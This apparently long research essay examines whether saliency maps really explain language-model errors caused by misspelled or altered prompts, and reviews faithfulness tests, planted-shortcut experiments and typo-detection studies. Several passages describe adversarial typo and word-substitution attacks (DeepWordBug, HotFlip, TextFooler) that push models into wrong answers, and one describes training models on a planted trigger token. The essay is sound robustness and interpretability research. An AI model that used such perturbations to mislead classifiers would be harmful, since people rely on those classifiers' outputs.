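Selection alone can't explain a change between the two maps, because "determine" was just as important to the search before it was misspelled. A reader would need the word's score in both prompts to tell whether the typo raised it. PromptRobust gives only colours, rescaled separately for each prompt, so "awful" could fade without any fall in its raw score.

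A fairer comparison would put typos in words that the search had ranked as unimportant. If those words also became dark whenever the model made an error, the selection effect would be a much less plausible explanation.

### Added text that improved the answer

In the last two pairs of maps, the answer changed from wrong to right when the instruction included irrelevant text. Zhu and colleagues moved these pairs to an appendix in the 2024 version and kept the four failures in the main text, so the main text has no maps of altered instructions that helped.

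In one example, the model had to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first. The first describes a minnow swimming below a duck and warns that "it" had better get away, and the second says that the duck had better get away. The model wrongly answered "entailment" until StressTest added "and true is true" to the instruction. Zhu and colleagues say that this addition raised the model's focus on the label "not_entailment" while the model continued to attend to "minnow" and "duck".

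Here too, colour moved towards a word in the instruction, yet the answer improved. So the fact that "Qetermine" is in the instruction isn't enough to make the shift towards it evidence of harm. Zhu and colleagues could reply that "not_entailment" is relevant to the task and that the model stayed focused on the important words in the sample. That distinction is reasonable, but it needs a definition of relevance that doesn't depend on knowing whether the answer was right. "Determine" tells the model what to do with the statement, so attention to it could easily have been described as helpful if the model had answered "negative".

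The focus on "minnow" and "duck" is also weak evidence that the model was reasoning correctly. The answer depends on which of the two animals "it" refers to, so a model that chose the wrong animal would probably need to process both words too, and the map could colour them deeply in either case.

PromptRobust's explanation of added text also changes with the outcome. When the model makes an error after a random string or StressTest phrase is added, the paper says that concentrating on both the sample and the added text makes the model more vulnerable. When the model answers correctly, it says that the added text helps the model concentrate on important words and labels. Both descriptions may be true of the cases examined, but someone who saw only the map would struggle to predict whether the model answered correctly.

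Added text also improved results beyond these two examples. Averaged over all tasks, CheckList's random strings gave GPT-4 a performance loss of −0.02, which is a very small gain. On the misleading SST-2 samples from AdvGLUE, the strings raised GPT-4's accuracy from 63.51% to 69.59%. Zhu and colleagues leave the reasons for future research. Any general explanation that attributes errors to distraction would also have to account for these gains.

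### Two scoring methods and an unnamed model

Zhu and colleagues call the results of the gradient and deletion maps similar. Agreement would be reassuring, but they do not report a correlation between the word scores or the share of prompts in which the darkest word was the same in both maps.

Even if gradient maps agreed closely with deletion maps, that would not be fully independent support. Deletion maps and DeepWordBug's ranking both measure the effect of removing a word, so the selection effect could again explain part of the agreement.

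It is also unclear which model produced the maps. Zhu and colleagues don't name it when they describe the maps or the scoring methods, and neither does the front page of their code repository, which lists "Visualization analysis" among its features. It can't have been ChatGPT or GPT-4, because computing gradients requires access to a model's weights. If it was one of the six models they kept, it was Vicuna, Llama 2, Flan-T5-large or Flan-UL2.

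The missing model name affects how we should interpret the typo example. Flan-UL2 lost very little accuracy on SST-2, so an error by that model would be unusual, and an explanation of it might not apply to many other cases. Vicuna did so badly with clean instructions that almost any change to the instruction might have turned its correct answer into an unusable reply, whether or not the change drew focus from "awful".

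It would also help to know whether DeepWordBug searched for typos using the same model that produced the map. Harmful typos rarely transferred well to other models, so a map from one model would reveal little about why the typos worked on another.

### The same reasoning applied to reordered tables

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, make a similar argument about a different kind of change. They study questions about tables, which a program writes into the prompt row by row. Reordering the rows and columns can change the model's answer, even though the facts in the table stay the same. Their method, Adversarial Table Permutation, uses gradients to search for an order that gives the correct answer a high loss.

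All ten open models in the experiment did worse on all three sets of table questions with the table orders that the search found. On one set, WTQ, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.46 out of 1 with tables in their original order, 0.31 after one random reordering, and 0.22 after the search. Another language model, Gemini 2.5, graded the answers by comparing them with the reference answers.

To explain the errors, Dong and colleagues examined one example in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name the sports competition with the largest average match attendance. The correct answer was the State of Origin series, with 62,202. The model answered correctly with the table in its original order. After the reordering, it copied much of the table with many mistakes and ended by giving the maximum as 62, without naming a competition.

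Unlike Zhu and colleagues, they used actual attention weights. In the middle layers, they measured how much the model's answer tokens attended to each table cell. They also measured attention between tokens in the table, both within rows and from the start of one row to the end of the previous row.

| Attention measured | Original order | Reordered |
|---|---|---|
| From the answer to the cell naming the State of Origin series | 0.0149 | 0.0032 |
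| From the answer to the cell containing 62,202 | 0.0082 | 0.0025 |
| Across row boundaries | 0.0174 | 0.0261 |
| Within rows | 0.0093 | 0.0086 |

Attention to the two cells that mattered fell by factors of 4.6 and 3.3, while attention across row boundaries rose by half. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that the new order misdirected the model's retrieval of information, and suggest that it formed associations between unrelated neighbouring rows.

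This evidence is better documented than the maps of misspelled prompts. Dong and colleagues name the model and give raw values, so readers don't have to judge changes from colours on different scales. But the evidence still comes from one example, in which the model made an error. They don't compare it with a reordered table that the model handled correctly, so the same changes in attention might also occur when reordering does no harm.

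Measuring attention from the answer is also a problem because the two answers are so different. The original is a short statement about the State of Origin series, while the later one copies seven rows of the table. To copy a row, a model probably needs to attend to it, so copying the other rows would spread its attention more widely. The lower figures for the State of Origin row could therefore result from the long, faulty reply rather than explain it.

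The reply also casts doubt on the idea that the model retrieved the wrong evidence, because the model seems to have found the right number and then failed to turn it into an answer. One of the rows it copied was the State of Origin series, with an attendance written as "62.202". It then gave the maximum as "62", the first two digits of the correct figure.

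## Does a highlighted word really drive the classification?

A reader who uses a saliency map to explain an error has to assume that a deep colour on "awful" means the answer depends on that word. Researchers have tested this assumption mainly on correctly spelled text, and the results for simple gradient maps are discouraging.

### Removing words and keeping words

The most common tests take words away. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two of them in 2020 as part of ERASER, a benchmark for explanations. Let p be the probability that the model gives its answer for the full text. The experimenter picks the few words that a map ranks highest and calculates

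comprehensiveness = p − (probability with those words removed)

sufficiency = p − (probability with only those words kept)

If the map is faithful, removing its top words should greatly lower the probability the model gives its predicted class, and keeping only those words should lower it little. High comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near zero are therefore good results. The invented numbers below compare two maps of the review "i had to look away - this was god awful", for which the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95.

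| Top two words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "god", "awful" | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| "look", "away" | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The first map does better on both measures. Its comprehensiveness is only 0.25 because "i had to look away" still sounds negative without the most important words. When a text has several clues, even a perfect ranking gets a low score, so there is no fixed pass mark. Experimenters compare maps of the same texts with each other and with a random ranking, usually repeating the comparison with different numbers of top words.

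Both measures depend only on how the map ranks the words, so a map would get the same result whether "awful" was slightly darker than "the" or twenty times darker. A claim that "awful" faded after a typo is about the size of its score, which neither measure captures.

### Prompts that nobody would write

Removal tests have a basic weakness because the shortened prompts are unlike anything the model saw in training, such as a review reduced to "god awful" and seven gaps. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. If the answer changes, the missing words may have mattered, or the model may be reacting to the broken text. The problem is probably worse for sufficiency tests, which remove most of the text, and it also affects the deletion scores used to make some maps.

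Comparing a map with a random ranking helps control for the effect of broken text, because random removal breaks the text too. If removing the map's top fifth of words lowers the label's probability far more than removing a random fifth, broken text is unlikely to be the whole reason. But removing some words disrupts a sentence more than removing others, so a map that happened to rank those words highly could do well in this comparison even if they weren't the evidence for the label.

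A more thorough reply is to train the model on text with gaps. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a model that their company, Guide Labs, built this way. During training, a special mask token replaces a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and the model learns to restore them. Text with a masked word therefore resembles the model's training data. A token's score is the fall in the output's logit when the mask replaces that token.

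Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for faithfulness. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model (agreement), and the intervention must be of a kind the model was trained on (validity). In their view, ordinary removal methods fail the validity condition, while gradients fail on agreement because they describe tiny changes and people usually want to know about large ones.

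The Steerling-8B score for a single token automatically meets the agreement condition because it is defined as the effect of masking that token. It may still mispredict the effect of masking two tokens together. The approach also can't establish whether saliency maps of existing models are accurate. Other researchers have fine-tuned models on masked text, but a fine-tuned model may not make the same errors for the same reasons as the original.

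Shilpika and colleagues take a weighted average over the tokens that could fill a position. This avoids gaps without retraining, because most of the weight goes to texts that are likely under the model.

### Controlling how much text remains

A softer kind of removal test takes the size of the scores into account by using them as probabilities. For sufficiency, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of keeping its embedding and a 20% chance of having it set to zero. For comprehensiveness, the chances are reversed. The experimenter then measures how much the next-token probabilities change.

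Huang and Chan found that a map can do well on the soft sufficiency test just because its scores are high. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on IMDb, whose film reviews are longer than those in SST-2, and counted how many tokens each set of scores kept on average. Random scores kept 80 tokens, plain gradients kept 21, and value zeroing, which measures the effect of blanking out a token's representation, kept 8. The random scores got 0.132 on the test, where higher is better, while the best of the six established methods got 0.089.

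Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π. For example, two tokens with scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. With α = 0.5, the scores become 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The tokens keep the same order, and every method keeps the same expected amount of text. They repeat the test for 19 values of π, from 0.05 to 0.95.

With this correction, every method beat random scores on the sufficiency test for SST-2, with both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. But on the comprehensiveness test, random scores ranked first out of nine for one model and second for the other. They ranked fourth out of eight for Llama-3.1-70B.

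One possible reason is that the test counts any change in the next-token probabilities, including shifts towards words that are not labels. Random gaps might disrupt the whole prompt and change the probabilities a lot while leaving the evidence for the label intact. Huang and Chan also acknowledge that zeroed embeddings may still differ from natural text, so the correction makes comparisons fairer but does not remove the original objection.

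They also ran a simpler test. They removed or restored 5% of the tokens at a time, in order of importance, and recorded how often the label differed from the original. A good map has a high number in the deletion column, because removing its top words soon changes the label, and a low number in the insertion column, because restoring those words soon brings the original label back.

| SST-2 | Deletion, Llama-3.1-8B | Insertion, Llama-3.1-8B | Deletion, Mistral-7B | Insertion, Mistral-7B |
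|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.287 | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.265 |
| Plain gradient | 0.274 | 0.222 | 0.283 | 0.209 |
| Input times gradient | 0.306 | 0.202 | 0.284 | 0.212 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.282 | 0.217 | 0.301 | 0.207 |
| Last-layer attention weights | 0.331 | 0.182 | 0.355 | 0.186 |
| Value zeroing | 0.346 | 0.175 | 0.349 | 0.190 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.325 | 0.216 | 0.317 | 0.202 |

Of the methods here, the plain gradient is the most similar to the gradient norm in PromptRobust's maps. It was no better than a random order at finding words whose removal changes the label, though it was somewhat better at finding words that restore the label. This gives little support for reading a dark word in those maps as the cause of an answer.

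Some of these comparisons are uneven. Value zeroing does well on the deletion test partly because it measures nearly the same thing. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, and for each dataset and model they chose the number of layers it combines that did best on their corrected tests. The other methods mostly ran with default settings. Integrated gradients used only 16 steps, fewer than its inventors found necessary.

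### Planting the decisive word

Another way to avoid broken text is to train a model for which the important words are already known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by planting a shortcut in the training data. They invented two tokens that appear nowhere else, copied some of the reviews, inserted one of the tokens at a random position in each copy, and set the label to match the token regardless of the review's content. These copies made the dataset 20% larger. A model trained on the combined data can learn to classify ordinary reviews by their content and the altered copies by their planted token.

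They then checked that the models had learned to use the planted tokens. On test reviews that all contained a planted token, the models averaged over 99.9% accuracy, while models trained only on the original data got 50%, which is chance. Nothing else in those reviews could predict the label, so the planted token had to be the most important one, and a faithful map should rank it first. On ordinary reviews, the models' accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points, so they had not come to rely only on the planted tokens.

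Two harder versions used pairs of tokens. In one, the planted token determined the label only if a second special token was also present. In the other, two tokens appeared in every altered review and their order determined the label. Bastings and colleagues scored each map by precision at k, the share of the k shortcut tokens that appear among the map's top k. They also recorded how far down the ranking a reader must go to find all the shortcut tokens.

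"Will You Find These Shortcuts?" tested gradients, input times gradient, integrated gradients and LIME on SST-2, IMDb and a set of toxic comments, with BERT and an older recurrent network. Some of the most popular configurations did badly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. Choosing logits or probabilities, or a norm or a dot product, could change the results considerably, so readers need to know more than that a map "uses gradients" to judge how much to trust it.

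The test is convincing because the right answer is known. But it covers an extreme case, in which one artificial token always determines the label. A method that finds such a token may still do badly on a real review, where the evidence is spread over several words.

In the 2025 conference paper *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues leave the training data unchanged and hide a made-up password in a long stretch of irrelevant text in the prompt. They ask Llama-2-7B for the password and check that it answers correctly. They then calculate the share of the total saliency score that goes to the tokens that should matter, which are the system prompt, the password sentence and the question. Existing methods gave over half of the total to irrelevant text even with only 100 tokens of context, and over 90% at 10,000 tokens. Much of the misplaced score went to common words such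 as "the" and "of", and to breaks between sentences.

These figures sound worse than they are, because thousands of tiny scores add up. If 60 tokens matter out of 4,000, and each scores ten times as high as each of the rest, together they still get only 13% of the total. That map would rank every relevant token at the top, and a reader would find the password immediately. The result for short prompts is harder to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues' own method beats the others by 10 to 30% on this test, but they designed the test and the method together, so the size of that lead needs confirmation elsewhere.

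### Scrambling the model

A map should also change if the model changes. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018 on image classifiers by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and making new maps along the way. Randomising the weights removes what the network learned, so a map that explains the learned behaviour should look very different afterwards. Maps made from plain gradients did change, but those from some other methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly did, because they mostly traced edges in the picture.

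Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, so a map that reliably coloured the wrong words would also pass.

In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) tested saliency maps on the principle that a map should stay the same when the model's way of deciding stays the same. In one test, they swapped words without changing the grammar. A model choosing between "he" and "she" should have similar maps for "The nun bought the son a gift because" and "The woman bought the boy a gift because". In another, they compared a model's maps with those of a smaller model trained to imitate it. This test is weaker because the smaller model can reach the same answers in a different way.

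### Two recent methods on film and product reviews

In 2026 several groups published new scoring methods and tested them on sentiment. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) shows the most striking lead. LTP, a decomposition method, starts from the direction that raises the chosen label's logit, passes it back through a frozen, linearised copy of the network, and multiplies the result by each token's embedding.

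They scored it with variants of the two removal measures. Disruption is the probability the model assigns to the right answer after the top tokens' embeddings are set to zero, and recovery is the probability when only those tokens are kept. They averaged each measure over different numbers of tokens and subtracted disruption from recovery, so a higher score is better. SQuAD, in the first column, is a set of questions whose answers appear in a given passage.

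| Total score | SQuAD, Llama-3.1-8B | IMDb, Llama-3.1-8B | IMDb, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1.75 | 1.49 | −1.18 |
| Plain gradient | −3.27 | 0.06 | 8.74 |
| Input times gradient | 29.15 | 1.69 | −18.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 61.61 | 11.12 | 15.89 |
| Mean attention weights | 72.40 | 11.53 | 31.85 |
| DePass | 59.16 | −15.84 | −12.06 |
| LTP | 74.78 | 30.17 | 26.32 |

Several methods come close to LTP on SQuAD but fall far behind it on IMDb with Llama-3.1-8B. Jantsch and colleagues explain that the answer to a SQuAD question is in one short span, while sentiment is spread over many tokens. The gap between LTP and the other methods is more meaningful than the drop in the totals, which is partly unavoidable because removing a few words from a review full of clues changes little under any ranking.

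LTP's lead doesn't hold for both models. On Llama-2-7B, averaging the attention weights did better than LTP, and input times gradient scored far below a random order. The size of the lead is also uncertain, because a second analysis in the same paper gives LTP a total of 38.26 on IMDb for what appears to be the same model and settings that scored 30.17 in the main comparison. Jantsch and colleagues used an established kind of test, but they removed tokens only from the reviews, not from the instruction. The IMDb results therefore don't show whether any of these methods would correctly score an instruction word such as "determine".

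*DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) scores tokens using dynamic mode decomposition, a technique from fluid mechanics. A language model computes an internal list of numbers for each token in a text. The technique treats these lists as successive states of a changing system and finds the matrix A that best predicts each list from the one before, h_{t+1} ≈ A h_t. It then extracts A's main patterns of change, called modes. A token's score is the total size of the change it causes along the top five modes.

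Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 1,000 product reviews. Their main measure is the share of important words that a saliency map finds, as labeled by GPT-4.1. On Llama-3.2-3B, the new method found 68% of those words in negative reviews and 76% in positive ones, compared with 60% and 66% for integrated gradients. These scores measure plausibility, because GPT-4.1 labeled the words that ought to matter to a sensible reader and had no access to what influenced the fine-tuned model's output.

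They also ran a removal test, which bears on faithfulness. The table shows the percentage drop in accuracy after they masked each method's top words, so a larger drop is better. PCA is a simpler way of extracting patterns from the same internal lists.

| Reviews and model | Integrated gradients | PCA | Dynamic mode decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, Llama-3.2-3B | 12.18 | 13.68 | 12.57 |
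| Negative, Qwen3-4B | 15.77 | 12.68 | 10.78 |
| Negative, Mistral-7B | 26.75 | 19.76 | 17.76 |
| Positive, Llama-3.2-3B | 15.17 | 18.67 | 19.26 |
| Positive, Qwen3-4B | 19.07 | 26.15 | 25.35 |
| Positive, Mistral-7B | 8.48 | 20.26 | 21.66 |

Joshi and colleagues' method came last on negative reviews for two of the three models, and last for two models on a dataset of hateful posts, although they write that it consistently came first or second. They did not test masking words in a random order, so we can't tell how much of any drop came from masking words at all, regardless of which ones. Their method did best on agreement with GPT-4.1, the measure they put first, but had no clear advantage on the measure that tests the model.

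Joshi and colleagues' method is also a poor fit for errors caused by typos in an instruction. Before looking for patterns, they subtract the internal numbers produced by a prompt that has the instruction but no review, treating the instruction's influence as noise. The scores also can't show which label a word favours, because the calculation doesn't use any output.

### Attention weights

Raw attention weights did surprisingly well in two of these comparisons, although researchers have debated since 2019 whether they explain anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace reported that attention weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could lead to nearly the same prediction. They argued that if a model would predict "negative" whether it attended to "awful" or to "the", the weight on "awful" can't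 be the reason for the prediction.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights of a finished model and left everything else alone. But a model learns its attention together with its other parts, so it might never produce the substituted weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to give the same predictions with different attention weights, and found this much harder on some datasets. They also pointed out that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. According to Shilpika and colleagues, Wiegreffe and Pinter's position is that the value of attention depends on what one means by an explanation and how one tests it.

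I think both sides have a point, and the newer results fit that.

Mean attention weights beat every other method on IMDb with Llama-2-7B, and last-layer weights had the best deletion score on SST-2 with Mistral-7B. These tests measure how well a method ranks words, and attention may rank the words of a review well without showing what the model did with them. For example, an attention weight has no sign, so it can't separate evidence for "negative" from evidence against it. When Huang and Chan froze the attention pattern and changed only the content of the tokens, several methods consistently did better than raw attention. They concluded that the model attends to some words that have little effect on its output.

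Most of the original argument concerned recurrent networks with a single layer of attention. A current language model has dozens of layers, each with many sets of attention weights, so "the attention on a word" depends on how someone chooses to summarize those weights.

### When methods disagree

Different saliency methods can give very different maps of the same prediction. Bastings and colleagues show an SST-2 review in which the token "eastwood" has the highest score under the gradient norm, the lowest under both input times gradient and LIME, and a middling one under integrated gradients. Someone who suspected that the classifier was reacting to the actor's name could find support for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

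For one review, a complaint about a noisy phone, Joshi and colleagues list the top words according to several methods. On Llama-3.2-3B, the top five words for integrated gradients and the top five for SHAP have only "scheduled" in common. The lists for that review contain 21 different words in all, and two random picks of five from 21 words would share 1.2 on average, so the two methods agreed no better than chance. On Qwen3-4B, they shared three words out of five. One review can't establish a general rate, but it shows how much two respected methods can disagree.

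Two maps can disagree and both be correct. In the toy model 5a + 2b + c, a sensitivity map correctly ranks a first, and a support map correctly ranks b first. This may partly explain the disagreement over "eastwood". A word that counts strongly against the label can rank first in an unsigned map, such as the gradient norm's, and last in a signed one.

Integrated gradients and SHAP are both meant to divide the same output among the words, so their disagreements can't be explained by saying that they measure different things. They can still legitimately differ, because they may use different baselines and they divide joint effects by different rules. A reader needs to know which baseline and rule suit the question, and the coloured text doesn't show this. If neither choice can be justified, a conclusion that holds under only one of them deserves little confidence.

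Ding and Koehn tried to settle such disagreements with a test based on grammar. They reasoned that when a language model picks a plural verb, a plural noun earlier in the sentence should score higher than any singular one. To isolate this choice, they replaced the model's last layer with one that predicts only singular or plural. On newspaper sentences where a transformer had chosen the correct form, input times gradient passed the test 55.1% of the time, barely above the 54.6% expected from random scores. Integrated gradients passed 74.1% of the time, and SmoothGrad, the variant with added noise, passed 85.1%. On the same sentences, integrated gradients did better than SmoothGrad for two kinds of recurrent network.

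Ding and Koehn also tried the gradient norm in a preliminary study and found it much worse. Their test assumes that a model uses grammar as people do, so they class it as a test of plausibility. Even so, the results depend on the model, so a method's success elsewhere is a weak reason to choose it.

### A limit on what scores can show

Better engineering can't solve every problem with saliency maps. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of attribution methods can't reliably determine something as simple as how the output changes when one input changes a little.

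The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output's change from a baseline, which may be an average over many inputs. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, and many people trust them for that reason.

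In such a model, the two properties together fix the score completely. The score of input j has to be

f_j(x_j) − (average of f_j over the baseline)

This expression contains the value of f_j at the real input and its average over the baseline, but it gives no information about the slope of f_j near the real input, which the question is about.

The problem appears even with two simple functions of a single input, where the baseline is 0 and the real input is 1. The first function is f(x) = x. The second rises as 3x until x = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − x. Both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in x from 1 raises the first output and lowers the second, and someone who sees only the score can't tell the two functions apart.

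Bilodeau and colleagues make this precise by supposing that the reader must guess which of two behaviours a model has, such as rising or falling. They rate a guessing rule by adding its worst-case chance of being right about rising models to its worst-case chance of being right about falling ones. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and no rule based only on the scores from a complete and linear method can guarantee a higher total.

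The proof requires the baseline to include points outside the small region that the question is about, as an all-zero embedding normally does. The family of possible models must also contain functions that bend as the second one did, which is true of reasonably sized neural networks but not of linear models.

The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that integrated gradients are wrong about any particular sentiment classifier. A trained model may behave much better than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested these methods on eight datasets of tables and images, but not text, and found that they often failed in practice too. Their proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, although they expect it to carry over to inputs with more than a few distinct values. Embeddings fit these conditions better than inputs that only record whether each word is present.

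Completeness still holds for the total despite the theorem, but one word's share of that total is not a prediction of what would happen if the word changed.

The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients because they are not complete and don't depend on a baseline. By definition, a gradient correctly measures the effect of an extremely small change to the input. Deletion scores are not complete either, and they correctly measure the effect of deleting one word. But neither guarantee extends to other changes, such as replacing "determine" with "Qetermine".

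Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly which change to test, then running the model many times with and without it. They found that this direct approach can outperform many complicated attribution methods. It works even for a model available only through an API, and the experimenter can choose changes that leave the prompt readable, such as correcting a misspelled word.

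## Do typos reliably show up in the map?

If a saliency map explains errors caused by typos, the altered words should stand out when the model makes an error but not when it answers correctly. PromptRobust's only typo example covers just the error case. A full check needs misspelled prompts of both kinds, and the altered words may or may not stand out in each, so there are four possible outcomes.

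| | Map changes | Map stays about the same |
|---|---|---|
| The typo causes an error | Expected if maps explain errors | The map misses the error |
| The typo causes no error | False alarm | Expected if maps explain errors |

To find out whether dark typos are linked to errors, we have to look at the maps for correct answers too. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 misspelled prompts wrong, and the typo is the darkest word in 70 of those 100. If the typo is also the darkest word in 630 of the 900 prompts with correct answers, the rate is 70% in both groups, so the colour doesn't help predict errors. If it is darkest in only 45 of those 900, then the typo is darkest in 115 prompts overall, and the model gets 70 of them (61%) wrong, compared with 10% of all the prompts.

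A map can change in two ways. The altered word may get a high score, as PromptRobust's explanation requires, or the scores of other words may change while the altered word's score stays low. Most of the available studies measure only one of these changes, and they alter the sample rather than the instruction.

### Typos that did not stand out

Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) ran the most direct test in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*. They trained five models (BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, GPT-2 and OPT) to classify film reviews, tweets and hateful posts, then added seven kinds of noise to the test texts. Four kinds changed characters within words, by inserting a random letter ("artfuVl"), replacing a letter with a random one ("Pell-established") or with its neighbour on the keyboard ("intelligegt"), or swapping letters for digits and symbols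 ("@r7ful"). The other three replaced whole words with related words, the model's mask token or its token for unknown words.

Marjanović and colleagues made maps with integrated gradients, input times gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, and measured the correlation between each map's scores and the positions of the altered words. A map that coloured only the altered words, all equally, would have a correlation of 1. Every correlation was between −0.3 and 0.3. They concluded that no combination of model and method preferentially highlighted any kind of altered word. For most models, SmoothGrad even gave slightly lower scores to words written with digits and symbols.

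An invented example shows how low 0.3 is. In a text of 20 words, let the decisive word score 1, the one misspelled word 0.5 and the other 18 words 0.1 each. The correlation is 0.37, so if typos had reliably come second in maps like this one, the correlation would have been higher than any in the study. The result is therefore evidence against a strong general tendency to highlight typos. But typos could still have stood out in a minority of texts, and the researchers did not calculate the correlation separately for texts that the models got wrong. The largest model had only about 350 million parameters.

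The study also has evidence for the case, among the four, in which neither the predictions nor the map changes much. Neighbouring-key typos and substitutions of related words typically harmed accuracy least and tended to change the integrated gradients maps least. Noise that did more harm, such as digits and symbols, usually changed those maps more. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that an unstable map can be a sign of an unstable model, even when the model's confidence stays high.

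This gives some reason to pay attention to changes in a map. However, the pattern holds across kinds of noise, which doesn't show that it holds for individual prompts, and the changed maps did not point to the altered words. Such a map might show a reader that the model is performing poorly but not which typo is responsible. The amount of change also depends on the method. Integrated gradients gave the most stable maps for BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, while SmoothGrad did for GPT-2 and OPT.

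### Substituted words that did

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) had more success linking highlighted words to errors in *Normal vs. Adversarial*. They studied relation extraction, in which a classifier predicts how two people or things named in a sentence are related. They replaced words other than the two names until the classifier gave a wrong answer, and scored the words with integrated gradients.

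They examined 3,868 errors by hand, all from one model and one way of choosing replacements. In 2,248 (58%), they found a high-scoring replacement superficially associated with the wrong label. In one sentence, the actress Mia Farrow "had" Vidal Sassoon give her a new look. The classifier correctly predicted no family relation between them, but when "birth" replaced "had", it labelled them as parent and child. In the training data, "birth" often appears in sentences about parents.

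Maps need to produce this outcome to explain errors, but the 58% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Li and colleagues examined only errors, so we don't know how often a replacement had a high score when the classifier still answered correctly. They also knew the wrong label when they judged whether a word was associated with it. HotFlip, the program that chose the replacements, uses gradients to find damaging ones, so a gradient-based map might well highlight its choices.

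HotFlip would also replace some high-scoring tokens by chance, because it replaced almost seven tokens per sentence on average. In 69% of the sentences, it replaced at least one of the three tokens that had scored highest, not counting the names. Seven tokens picked at random from a 40-token sentence would include at least one of the top three about 45% of the time.

Li and colleagues also compared the scores at the altered positions before and after the change, using another dataset and another program for choosing replacements. Most replacements scored about the same as the original word. A high score for an altered word therefore doesn't necessarily mean that focus moved towards the alteration, since the original word may have scored just as high.

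Typos may also cause errors differently from word substitutions. "Birth" is a real word with associations the classifier learned in training, so it adds false evidence to the sentence. "Qetermine" probably has no such association with either label, and more likely does harm by removing the information that "determine" carried. Such a typo, like c in the toy model 5a + 2b + c, contributes nothing to the misspelled prompt's score, so a faithful map of support would leave it blank.

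A map can be correct even if it gives the typo a low saliency score, because the typo may have caused the error by removing information. The evidence is then in the map of the clean prompt, where the correctly spelled word scores higher than the typo does.

How much information a typo removes depends partly on the tokeniser. *TokSuite* found that tokenisers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to noise than those that use smaller pieces and so split misspelled words more consistently.

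The distinction between typos and substitutions isn't sharp, though. A fragment of a misspelled word can have its own associations, as "neg" might in "youneg", and a substitution can introduce an unfamiliar token, as a typo can. Li and colleagues found that 40% to 55% of the altered sentences in each of their experiments contained a replacement token that never appeared in the training data, and they suggest that unfamiliar tokens are a second, lesser cause of the errors.

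### Looking for altered words in a ranking

Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, used saliency scores to detect texts that had been altered to cause an error. They tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a related classifier, on texts altered with DeepWordBug and with the word-substitution programs TextFooler and BERT-Attack.

Tuck and Verma's results are more favorable to saliency maps than those of Marjanović and colleagues, but differences in method may explain this. In Yelp reviews with one to six altered words, a gradient ranking placed more than 80% of the altered words in its top 20, whether the alterations were typos or substitutions. However, Tuck and Verma kept only the texts in which the alterations had caused an error, and DeepWordBug starts with words that were already important. They also added up the gradient norms of a word's fragments, which can raise the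 score of any word that a typo splits, whereas Marjanović and colleagues averaged them. A top 20 is also a lenient threshold, since it would include almost every word of a typical SST-2 review.

Integrated gradients seem to be worse than plain gradients at finding altered words. The extended version of *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) scores each method's ranking of words, with 1 meaning that all the altered words come first. For substitutions in news articles, plain gradients scored above 0.7 and integrated gradients scored about 0.64, regardless of the number of integration steps.

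To detect altered texts, Tuck and Verma masked the 20 words with the highest gradients, one at a time, and measured how far the model's internal representation of the text moved. They then trained a small neural network to recognise altered texts from the pattern of movements. On average, the representation moved 1.93 times as far in altered texts as in normal ones. The ratio was almost as high, at 1.88, when they masked random words instead, so the instability seems to affect the whole text and not just the altered words.

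They also asked whether better rankings led to better detection. The correlation was 0.66 for BERT-Attack and 0.52 for TextFooler, but −0.10 for DeepWordBug, not significantly different from zero. They concluded that typos work differently from word substitutions and that detecting them requires other strategies.

The detection accuracies for DeepWordBug suggest a more favourable reading.

| Dataset | RoBERTa, random words | RoBERTa, gradient ranking | DeBERTa, random words | DeBERTa, gradient ranking |
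|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 78.1% | 89.5% | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| IMDb | 93.6% | 95.8% | 92.9% | 96.8% |
| Yelp | 78.1% | 92.7% | 79.3% | 93.1% |

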